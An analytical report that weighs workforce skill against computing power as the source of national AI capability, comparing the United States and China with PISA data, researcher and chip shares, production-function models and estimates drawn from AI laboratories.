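# Does workforce human capital or compute decide national AI capability?

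## What counts as human capital, compute and national AI capability

In 2025, 41% of the world's elite AI researchers worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. But American companies released the strongest models, and the United States had about seven times as much AI computing power as China, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

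Economists have long asked whether nations get ahead through the skills of their people, which they call human capital, or through the equipment and money those people have to work with. In AI, the equipment is mainly specialized chips, and the processing power they supply is called compute. Governments act on both human capital and compute. They fund schools and doctorates and set visa rules for researchers. They also subsidize data centers, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

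In their Carnegie study, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang describe the contest between American and Chinese models as essentially a "proxy competition for talent". But by their own count, China has more of the talent, and its models are second best. Compute may outweigh talent, a count of conference authors may miss the people who matter most, or models may lag talent by some years, in which case China would take the lead later. Choosing between these explanations requires more precise terms than "talent" and "AI power".

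### Three meanings of human capital

Human capital is the knowledge and skill that make people's work more productive. Writers on AI apply the term to three groups of people, often without saying which.

The widest group is the whole workforce, whose average skill is usually estimated from international school tests. The best known is PISA, which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports mean science scores of 538 in Japan, 527 in Estonia and 502 in the United States, against 482 across OECD countries. Students of that age gain roughly 20 points in a year of school, which would put the average Estonian student a little more than a year ahead of the average American, though the OECD warns against applying that conversion mechanically between countries. The scores also measure the skills of future workers,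 not current ones.

Research laboratories recruit from a much smaller group, the top tail of the skill distribution. For laboratories, the number of people in this group matters more than the average skill level, and that number depends heavily on population size. The OECD reports that 8% of American students were top performers in mathematics in PISA 2025, meaning they reached Level 5 or 6, the highest levels. That matched the OECD average, while the share in Singapore was 37%. But the United States has about 3.58 million 15-year-olds in school, so 8% comes to roughly 290,000 students. Singapore, with about six million inhabitants of all ages, would need some 775,000 15-year-olds to match that number.

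American scores also spread unusually widely. In science, 13% of American students were top performers, against 7% across the OECD, and the gap between the country's high and low achievers was among the largest of any participant. These headcounts are rough because too few American schools and students took part to meet PISA's standards, and the OECD cannot rule out a meaningful bias in either direction. Nobody can work out a national headcount for China, because the 54% share of top performers in mathematics covers only Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang (B-S-J-Z), four rich jurisdictions that, as the Australian news site EducationHQ points out, do not represent the whole country.

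The narrowest group is AI researchers. The main talent studies, Carnegie's included, define an elite AI researcher as someone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that had 25,677 authors in 2025. This definition is convenient but crude, because it gives a doctoral student listed fourth on a paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory and excludes engineers who build unreleased models at companies but have no paper at the conference.

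This stock can also move between countries, which the skills of a whole population cannot. Only 13% of elite researchers took their first degree in the United States, but 34% worked there. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework for comparing nations that the Government Accountability Office wrote for the US Congress, notes that a nation that attracts top researchers strengthens itself and weakens the countries they leave. Higher test scores in one country do not reduce the skills of another country's population.

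A country can be strong in one kind of human capital and weak in another. The United States has a middling average score in mathematics, but it has a great many top performers and far more AI researchers than its own universities would supply. Estonia has a high average, but with about 1.3 million people it cannot have a large number of top performers, however good its schools are.

### Compute, and the capital that buys it

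Compute is the processing power available for training, testing and running AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) treats it as a critical input at every stage, from development to everyday use. Compute can be pictured as a stock of chips in data centers, but chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the power of one Nvidia H100 chip. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from Epoch AI's data that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power. On those figures, the average chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

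A national compute total also depends on whether analysts count the chips located in a country, the chips its companies own, or the chips its AI developers use. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at that time, and that the best-funded American developers together probably used under half. A country's chip stock is therefore only a loose guide to how much compute its frontier AI laboratories have available.

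Developers use compute in three ways. They run experiments, which include testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. They carry out the final training runs that produce released models. They also run those models to answer users' requests.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run, the usual focus of public discussion, as only the last step of a long and expensive exploration. It draws on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI also spent most of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and other research. This matters for comparing compute with talent because experiments depend on both. A researcher needs chips to find out whether an idea works, and chips are worth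 little to a laboratory that has run out of ideas to test.

Capital is the money that pays for both staff and compute. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025. Of that, $4.1 billion went on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving users, leaving around $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Revenue was $4.5 billion, so investors covered more than half of its expenses. Spending has grown quickly since, with compute and infrastructure costing Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

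A budget like this does not show that compute matters more than people, since a company can spend little on something it could not do without. Capital also makes countries harder to compare. A rich country can buy chips and offer high salaries at the same time, so it will tend to look strong on both compute and human capital, and an observer may credit the chips or the AI researchers with the effects of money. Export controls help people studying this question separate the effects of chips and money, because they leave Chinese companies with money that cannot buy the chips they want.

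### Building the strongest models and using AI widely

National AI capability also has two parts. GAO separates development, which is creating and refining AI systems, from deployment, which is adopting them in practical settings. This report uses the corresponding terms frontier capability, meaning the ability to build the most capable models of the day, and diffusion, meaning the use of AI across the whole economy. Analysts measure frontier capability by test results, and often express the gap between two countries as a capability lag, the number of months one country's best model takes to match the other's earlier best. They measure diffusion with figures such as the share of businesses that use AI.

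A country can have frontier capability without wide diffusion, or the reverse, and human capital and compute probably matter differently to each. A fairly small group of specialists with an enormous number of chips can build a frontier model, so top researchers and compute are the likelier explanation of frontier capability. Diffusion depends on millions of nurses, clerks, engineers and managers working out what the tools are good for, so average skill is the likelier explanation there. These workers need not live in the country that built the model, because many developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that in the first months of 2026 the best of these trailed the best closed models by only about four months.

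Expert opinion is similar. GAO asked 57 experts to rank the factors that matter most for AI development and deployment. For development, they overwhelmingly ranked research first, followed by data. For deployment, their rankings were spread much more evenly across five factors. The survey does not show whether talent or compute matters more, because research requires both.

Kerry and Mishra (2026), in *What national AI plans get wrong and how to fix them*, argue that AI creates value only inside real industries, so countries should build up data, institutions, skilled people and local expertise as well as computing capacity. Their examples are mostly countries that specialize in what they already do well, such as Germany in industrial automation, but they do not test whether such countries gain more from AI than others do. GAO notes that outdated government computer systems slow adoption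 in the United States, while some poorer countries have fewer such systems in the way.

Compute still matters for diffusion because running AI models takes chips. A country without enough chips of its own must rent them or buy access from abroad, which leaves it dependent on foreign suppliers.

### What "decide" can mean

Saying that talent or compute "decides" national AI capability may mean that differences in that input explain which countries are ahead today. In that sense, compute looks like the better candidate on the opening figures, since the United States leads in compute and in models but not in resident elite researchers. But two countries are a very small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

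Saying that an input "decides" AI capability may also mean that it is the scarcest input, the one that would most improve a country's AI if the country had a little more of it. The scarcest input can vary by country, and it need not be the one that explains how countries rank. If every leading country had plenty of chips and was equally short of good researchers, researchers would be the scarcest input everywhere but would explain none of the differences between countries. Similarly, compute could account for the American lead even if an American laboratory would gain more from spending its next dollar on researchers' salaries than on compute.

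The claim may instead be a forecast, in which case it matters which input is changing and how soon the change shows up in models. GAO allows for this reading by distinguishing a nation's current capabilities from its ability to sustain and improve them. China's share of elite researchers is growing, from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, but so is the United States' share of new AI compute, which has been 72% since 2022 and was 78% in the first half of 2026.

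The inputs also take effect at very different speeds. A company can install chips within months or a few years of ordering them, whereas few of the 15-year-olds who sat PISA in 2025 will finish a doctorate before the mid-2030s. Their scores cannot explain any ranking of countries today, though they might help to predict a later one. People arguing about education and AI often confuse the two. The claim that America will fall behind because its schools are weak is a forecast, so the current American lead does not refute it, and even if it proves right, it will not show that schools explain who leads now.

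### Why national AI indices do not settle the question

Several organizations publish composite indices, which merge many indicators into one score per country. These indices can't settle whether human capital or compute matters more, because whoever builds one must first decide how much weight to give researchers relative to chips.

GAO's framework sorts the relevant factors under four pillars: science and technology, human capital, governance, and the economy. Analysts choose an outcome, pick indicators, convert them to a common scale, weight them and combine them. GAO leaves the weights to the analysts, who may treat all indicators equally or favor those they consider more relevant.

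Two hypothetical countries show how much that choice matters. Country A scores 9 out of 10 for compute and 3 for researchers, while country B scores 5 for compute and 6 for researchers.

| Method | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 6.0 | 5.5 | A |
| Average, 60% weight on researchers | 5.4 | 5.6 | B |
| Square root of the two scores multiplied | 5.2 | 5.5 | B |

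The leader changes once researchers receive more than about 57% of the weight. It also changes at equal weights if the analyst multiplies the scores instead of adding them, because a low score on either input reduces a product more than a sum. GAO similarly warns that a nation with strong research investment and few AI researchers can score high under one method but not another. Haag (2026) also cautions in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the US Federal Reserve Board, that weighting and aggregation biases in composite indices may obscure important parts of a country's AI capacity.

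An index's results also depend on choices made before weighting. Counting researchers per head of population favours Singapore, while counting total researchers favours the United States and China. Many indices also combine causes, such as research spending, with results, such as patents, and GAO observes that a count of AI researchers can serve as either. An index that includes researchers and chips in its definition of capability cannot show that researchers or chips produce capability.

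GAO recommends that analysts rerun their calculations with different weights and report whether the ranking changes. This is sound practice and shows how much a ranking depends on the weights, but it cannot identify the right ones. Choosing the right weights requires knowing how researchers and chips combine to produce better models. So does choosing whether to add or multiply the scores, since adding them assumes that enough chips can make up for any shortage of people.

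## How researchers and compute combine in theory

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. It is a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input. An AI laboratory's inputs are researchers and research compute, the chips that run experiments. Its output is research effort, which leads to better methods. Anyone who builds an index by adding or multiplying scores for researchers and chips has chosen a production function, perhaps without realizing it.

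### The elasticity of substitution

One of the simplest production functions is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Here Y is research effort, K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, doubling either input alone raises Y by 41%, and doubling both doubles Y.

Cobb-Douglas builds in one assumption about how easily chips can replace people. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function lets that vary:

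Y = [γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ (rho) is shorthand for a fraction that depends on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025) use this function to model AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their model, if researchers' salaries double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research effort at the lowest cost will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher.

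When σ is 0, the inputs are perfect complements. A laboratory needs them in a fixed proportion, as a taxi company needs cars and drivers, and higher salaries do not change the mix. The scarcer input limits output, so Y is the smaller of K and L.

When σ is 1, the CES formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If salaries double, the laboratory doubles its compute per researcher, so the split of its budget stays the same.

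When σ is above 1, the inputs substitute easily for each other. At σ = 2.58, the laboratory would move to six times as much compute per researcher. As σ grows very large, Y approaches a plain weighted average of the two inputs, which is what most composite indices use.

In AI research, compute and researchers could plausibly be close substitutes or barely substitutable at all. Whitfill and Wu point out that researchers with few chips can design their experiments more carefully or test ideas at small scale. Skeptics reply that somebody eventually has to try the idea in a large and expensive run. Whitfill and Wu's estimates do not settle the question, because one version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 and another gave about zero.

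### A worked example with China and the United States

The shares of researchers and compute given earlier are enough for a rough calculation. China has 0.41 of the world's researchers (L) and 0.10 of its compute (K), while the United States has L = 0.34 and K = 0.72. Both inputs start with equal weight.

Under Cobb-Douglas, American output is the square root of 0.72 × 0.34, or 0.49, and Chinese output is the square root of 0.10 × 0.41, or 0.20, so the United States leads by a factor of 2.4. Under perfect complements, each country's output is the smaller of its two numbers, 0.34 for the United States and 0.10 for China, and the United States leads by a factor of 3.4.

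At an elasticity of 2.58, ρ is 1.58/2.58, or 0.612. Raising the American inputs to that power gives 0.818 for compute and 0.517 for researchers. Their average is 0.667, and raising this to the power 1/0.612 gives an output of 0.52. The same steps for China give 0.244 and 0.579, an average of 0.412 and an output of 0.23. American output is therefore 2.2 times China's.

| Elasticity of substitution | United States | China | Ratio |
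|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 2.9 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.4 |
| 2.58 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 0.53 | 0.26 | 2.1 |

The United States leads in every row because its advantage in compute is 7.2 to 1, while China's advantage in researchers is only 1.2 to 1. Changing the weights affects the result more than changing the elasticity. Under Cobb-Douglas, the American lead is 1.4 to 1 if compute's weight, γ, is 25% and 4.2 to 1 if it is 75%. The two countries are equal when 7.2^γ × (0.34/0.41)^(1−γ) = 1, so γ = 0.187/(0.187 + 1.974) = 0.087. China therefore leads only if compute's weight is below about 9%, which makes the weight on researchers more than ten times as large.

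The elasticity of substitution matters far more to a government deciding whether to invest in compute or researchers. Under perfect complements, doubling China's compute would double its output, and doubling its researchers would add nothing. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling either would add 41%. At an elasticity of 2.58, doubling compute would add only 27% and doubling researchers would add 68%, even though a lack of chips is why China trails in that case.

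The perfect-complements result is the least reliable because it depends on the choice of units. Using world shares assumes that the world's present mix of researchers and chips is exactly the mix that research requires. If each researcher needs only a quarter of the compute that this mix implies, China has enough chips for 0.40 units of research and the United States has enough researchers for only 0.34, so China leads. If each researcher needs twice as much, the American lead grows to a factor of 6.8. Under Cobb-Douglas, the units cancel out of the ratio between the two countries. In the cases between perfect complements and Cobb-Douglas, changing the units has the same effect as changing the weights.

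The inputs are also crude. Many of the conference authors counted in the researcher shares work at universities with few chips, not at frontier laboratories. The shares weight every author equally. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that by this logic enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

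The compute shares have a similar problem because they cover all AI chips, most of which are used for something other than research, such as serving users. If both countries use the same fraction of their chips for research, the ratio of American to Chinese research compute is the same as the ratio for all chips. If the American fraction were half the Chinese one, the ratio would fall from 7.2 to 3.6 and the Cobb-Douglas lead from 2.4 to 1.7.

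### Why a large gap in inputs can become a small gap in models

Research effort has to produce better algorithms before it produces better models, and Whitfill and Wu write that step as a second equation:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and θ (theta) is a scaling constant. The exponent φ (phi) sets how far past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ were 0.5, a country with 2.4 times the research effort of another would improve its algorithms only 1.6 times as fast, starting from the same level.

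When research effort and algorithmic efficiency grow quickly, even a large gap in effort puts a country only a short time behind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes, as a rough calibration, that both triple every year. On that assumption, a country with 2.4 times less effort has the algorithms the leader had about ten months ago, even if neither country learns from the other.

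In practice, countries learn a great deal from each other. Knowledge is what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of AI's effects on the world economy from the research institute Epoch AI, also treats trained models as non-rival, because a developer can copy a model's parameters any number of times without training it again. Ideas reach other countries through published papers and researchers who change employers. Open-weight releases give them the trained model itself. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers part of the stronger model's ability even when its owner keeps the parameters secret.

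A follower therefore needs fewer researchers and experiments, since the leader has already found out which ideas fail. It also needs less training compute, because methods have improved since the leader trained its model. Epoch AI estimates that the compute required for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a country with 7.2 times less compute and equally good methods could match one of the leader's models about 13 months after its release.

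The delay could be much shorter. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Those rates would shorten the 13 months to between six and nine. A reader replying on LessWrong objected that a few models drive the result, among them Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any follower looks efficient next to those models, so the higher figures are better read as the speed of catching up with inefficient leaders than as the general pace of progress.

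When research methods spread between countries, differences in researchers explain less of the gap in national AI capability, while the role of compute is less affected. If every method reached every country at once, China's additional researchers would help American laboratories as much as Chinese ones, and only the chips would still differ. Researchers give their own country an advantage to the extent that their employers keep discoveries secret or other countries lack people who can understand and reproduce them.

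### Effective compute as the only measure

Erdil and colleagues come close to a theory of AI capabilities with one input, "effective compute", which is raw compute multiplied by software efficiency. If this year's methods need half as much computation as last year's for the same result, each unit of compute now counts as two. They treat effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities, a term from statistics for a single number that holds all the relevant information. Spending on research raises the efficiency of software and hardware, and researchers affect capabilities only through those gains.

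Their main evidence is the success of scaling laws, simple formulas that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. They also cite a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1976 that the human visual cortex had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the day. At the usual pace of improvement in chips, closing that gap would take about 40 years, and computer vision did approach human performance around 2016.

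Under this theory, China can overtake the United States with its present chips only if its software is more than 7.2 times as efficient as American software. At Epoch AI's sixfold yearly rate of improvement, Chinese laboratories would need to be about 13 months ahead in methods and keep those methods to themselves.

The strongest evidence against a single measure of algorithmic progress comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with the transformer design, which today's leading models use, and with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The value of the better algorithm thus depended on how much compute the user had, so no single multiplier could describe it.

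Gundlach and colleagues estimate total gains of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023 when they extrapolate to 2023 training budgets, with 88% (on a logarithmic scale) coming from two changes that help more at larger scale. For a developer with a tiny budget, they estimate gains of perhaps 20-fold. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models, so the high figures depend on extrapolating a fitted curve a long way. They also acknowledge that better tuning might have helped the older design. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar pattern, in which the transformer gives gains of 10 to 50 times at large scale and some other innovations have no effect or do harm when compute is scarce.

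This limits how much a follower can gain from borrowed ideas, because a published method is open to everyone but more useful to a country with more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show how far this could go by replacing the usual formula, capability = A × T (algorithms times training compute), with an extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T. If two countries share algorithms too advanced for either to use fully, capability becomes T × T, and a 7.2-fold gap in compute becomes a 52-fold gap in capability. The units of capability are arbitrary, so only the direction of the change is meaningful. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest another reading of the evidence, that developers may have found methods that suit large compute budgets because their budgets were growing. If so, a country short of chips would have good reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

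Effective compute also leaves out the supply of data and the difference between making an existing ability cheaper and creating a new one, as Erdil and colleagues acknowledge. They note that distillation does much more of the former. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. In that second stage, models learn to solve problems and write code. Many estimates of algorithmic progress cover only the first stage.

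Epoch AI also published outside reviews of the model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that it leaves out the compute used for research experiments, which he believed exceeded the compute used for either training or useful work for customers. Without research compute, the model cannot be used to tell whether a laboratory has too few chips to test its ideas, which is the main way that compute could hold back a country rich in researchers. The economist Ben Golub criticized the model for assuming that people and AI always complement each other to the same degree, since AI systems that now assist skilled workers might later supervise or replace them.

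### When AI systems do the research

The calculations so far treat compute and labor as separate inputs, but they stop being separate when AI systems can do a researcher's work. Whitfill and Wu define total research labor as H + A × K_inf / c, where H is human researchers, K_inf is the compute available for running AI systems, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs. A also appears in this formula because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Golub objects to the idea of accumulating "digital workers", because users switch copies of a model on and off as needed, and only the ideas and the chips accumulate. His version has the same implication for comparing countries, since AI labor will be wherever the chips are.

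In the two-country example, suppose AI systems worldwide supply m times as much research labor as all elite researchers together, and each country's share of that labor is proportional to its compute. The United States then has 0.34 + 0.72m units of labor and China has 0.41 + 0.10m. China's lead in labor disappears when m reaches about 0.11. If AI systems do as much research as people do (m = 1), the United States has 1.06 units against China's 0.51, and its Cobb-Douglas lead rises from a factor of 2.4 to 3.9.

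The calculation assumes that AI can take over any part of the job. Erdil and colleagues expect that it eventually will, and Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* states the assumption explicitly. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, treats them as complements, and assumes AI can do a share α of them. However much compute a laboratory has, its research capacity cannot exceed L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is human researchers and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the limit is about six times what the human researchers could do alone if half the tasks are automated, and about 370 times if 90% are.

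The limit is proportional to L, so a country with more researchers has a higher limit. This could let China take the lead, but only under narrow conditions. With half the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, the formula still puts the United States ahead by a factor of 1.4 when AI supplies ten times the labor of all elite researchers. China moves ahead only when AI labor exceeds about 60 times that of elite researchers, by which point both countries have nearly all the AI labor they can use. Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would raise that threshold.

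Human researchers could matter less as AI improves, or they could become the bottleneck, depending on how many tasks are hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues add experimental compute, training compute and data to the list of possible bottlenecks. They hesitate to commit to a formula for how people, AI and compute combine, because nobody yet understands well enough how AI systems that do research differ from human researchers.

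Both 2026 papers also examine whether the process could sustain itself, with better AI producing better algorithms ever faster while chips and human researchers stay fixed. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They calculate that for progress to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from models that had improved by roughly 16 points, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

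Tadepalli finds that the share of tasks AI can do and the work it gets from each unit of compute must both improve fast enough. People become the bottleneck if AI doesn't learn to do more tasks, and a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks if efficiency doesn't improve. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of the event.

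Crossing the threshold would matter for the ranking of countries because it would counteract spillovers. A follower stays roughly the same number of months behind when progress is steady, but if progress accelerates, that lag means a growing difference in capability. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill could then become large gaps in power between companies and between states.

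## Evidence from inside AI laboratories

Theory does not determine the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, or the weight of compute in research. Laboratories decide every year how many people to hire and how many chips to rent, so their past decisions provide some evidence about both quantities, as do experiments and surveys. All of this evidence is thin because companies keep their best data secret.

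### What four companies' choices imply

Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI for 2016 to 2024, Google's DeepMind for 2014 to 2024, Anthropic for 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. Each observation is one company in one year. Their main estimates use 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25.

Their method assumes that a company buys whatever mix of staff and compute gets its research done at the lowest cost. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, such a company shifts toward compute, and the size of the shift reveals how easily one input replaces the other:

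ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Whitfill and Wu estimate how much AI companies increase research compute (K) relative to the number of staff (H) when average pay (w) rises relative to the price of renting a unit of compute (r). The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the slope of the line that best fits ln(K/H) against ln(w/r). They compare each company only with itself in other years, so lasting differences between companies do not distort the slope. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which makes people and compute close substitutes.

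They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, because a laboratory that trains bigger models probably has to test its ideas in bigger experiments. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by the compute used in a frontier training run. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make people and experiments perfect complements.

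An invented example shows how the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute can depend on whether compute is measured by total quantity or by the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. Since 2^2.58 is about 6, the elasticity is 2.58. Now suppose that frontier training runs also grew sixfold over the same period. Each researcher still has as many near-frontier experiments as before, but each experiment costs three times as much relative to pay (six times the compute at half the relative price). Measured in experiments, the elasticity is zero, because the company's mix of people and experiments did not change with their relative price.

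Compute became far cheaper relative to pay, but training runs grew faster than the price fell. The relative importance of human capital and compute therefore depends on whether laboratories can learn what they need from small experiments. Headcounts and prices aren't enough to determine that.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | All research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
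|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used in place of company pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the elasticity in the first column is 0.89, which is below 1 and no longer describes easy substitution. The estimate for 2020 onwards, the period most like the present, has a standard error of 0.67 and could also be below 1.

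The second column looks steadier partly because of an assumption in the data. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training. They took the ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes and training compute appears on both sides of the equation, so the fact that this version accounts for 98% of the variation is not evidence for it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that if the true ratio changed over time, this estimate "could be badly wrong".

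The headcounts are also rough because they include sales and operations staff, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites. Much of the variation comes from companies increasing their training compute over time, so it is hard to separate a response to prices from simple growth. The study provides the only direct estimate of its kind, and it puts the elasticity anywhere from zero to well above 2.

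Whether experiments must be run near frontier scale also depends on the methods being tested, since some bring substantial gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. In one example, a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 at 10^25, so a laboratory that could do only the smaller run might discard it. In another, a company improves its algorithms about threefold as measured at this year's training budget and 2.5-fold as measured at last year's, which was a third as large. If real figures are similar, a laboratory a year or so behind in compute would lose little by experimenting at a third of frontier scale, while a university group working at a hundred-thousandth of it would miss a good deal.

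### The weight of compute in research

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute (the Cobb-Douglas case) and estimate the weight of each. Under this assumption, a company that minimizes its costs spends a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's weight. Douglas and Verstyuk found that American research and development organizations pay about 80% of their value added to employees, so they gave labor a weight of 0.80 and compute a weight of 0.20.

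These weights are also output elasticities, so 1% more compute raises research output by 0.2%. Doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 74%, and doubling compute would raise it by 15%.

Douglas and Verstyuk checked the weights against several decades of American data. They estimated computing power from official investment statistics and measured labor by employment in computer-related occupations. Computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. This matches a weight of 0.20 on compute, under which output doubles once for every five doublings of compute. Their model accounts for 93% of the variation in patents and 88% in papers. Those percentages are weaker evidence than the match with the ten-year doubling, because two series that both rise for decades will fit each other well almost regardless of the weights.

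Douglas and Verstyuk's model fits data on AI capabilities less well. They combined 8,858 benchmark tests into an index that doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the model predicts. They suspect their computing data understate AI's growing share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 and 18% in 2022.

Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that even if compute has a weight of only 0.20, growth in compute has been the main force behind AI progress, because it grew so much faster than the workforce. If the same weight holds across countries, the 7.2-fold American advantage in compute is worth a factor of 1.48 in research output and China's 1.2-fold advantage in elite researchers is worth 1.16, so the United States still leads by a factor of about 1.3.

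The weights come from a sector in which few organizations train large AI models. They reflect how a typical research employer divides its spending, which is very different from how a frontier laboratory does.

### How far research skill saves compute

Budget data count every employee as one unit of labor, so they don't measure skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures a skill it calls experimental research taste, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The study recorded how much compute a participant needed to reach a given result.

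The test has eight tasks, which include choosing training data, training language models, modeling human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details private so that AI models cannot train on them, but they published one sample task that is not in the test. In it, the participant has about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million, so that a small model trained on them predicts clean text as well as possible.

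Participants describe each experiment in words. The same AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes everyone's code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results, so programming ability doesn't affect the comparison. Each participant has 40 hours of chip time.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and barred them from using AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its benchmark.

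The best AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that benchmark by a factor of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it needed about 17 hours of chip time to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Weaker models did far worse. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, meaning the best experts matched its final result with about 7% of its chip time, or less than three hours.

The comparison between o1 and the experts is good evidence that skill can replace compute, at least on a small scale. The chip and the coding agent were the same, and better judgment cut the compute needed about fourteenfold. The experts also differed widely from one another, but Jaffe and Sherburn give no figure for the spread, so the study doesn't show how much compute a brilliant researcher saves compared with an average one. That figure would matter most for deciding whether to measure a workforce by the number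 of its researchers or by their ability.

The records show some of the ways skill saves compute. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. They also changed one thing at a time and cancelled about five experiments per attempt that were going badly, while Opus 5.5 cancelled fewer than two. A researcher who can predict the result of an experiment does not need to run it. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best models' errors were about halfway between the error of a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows.

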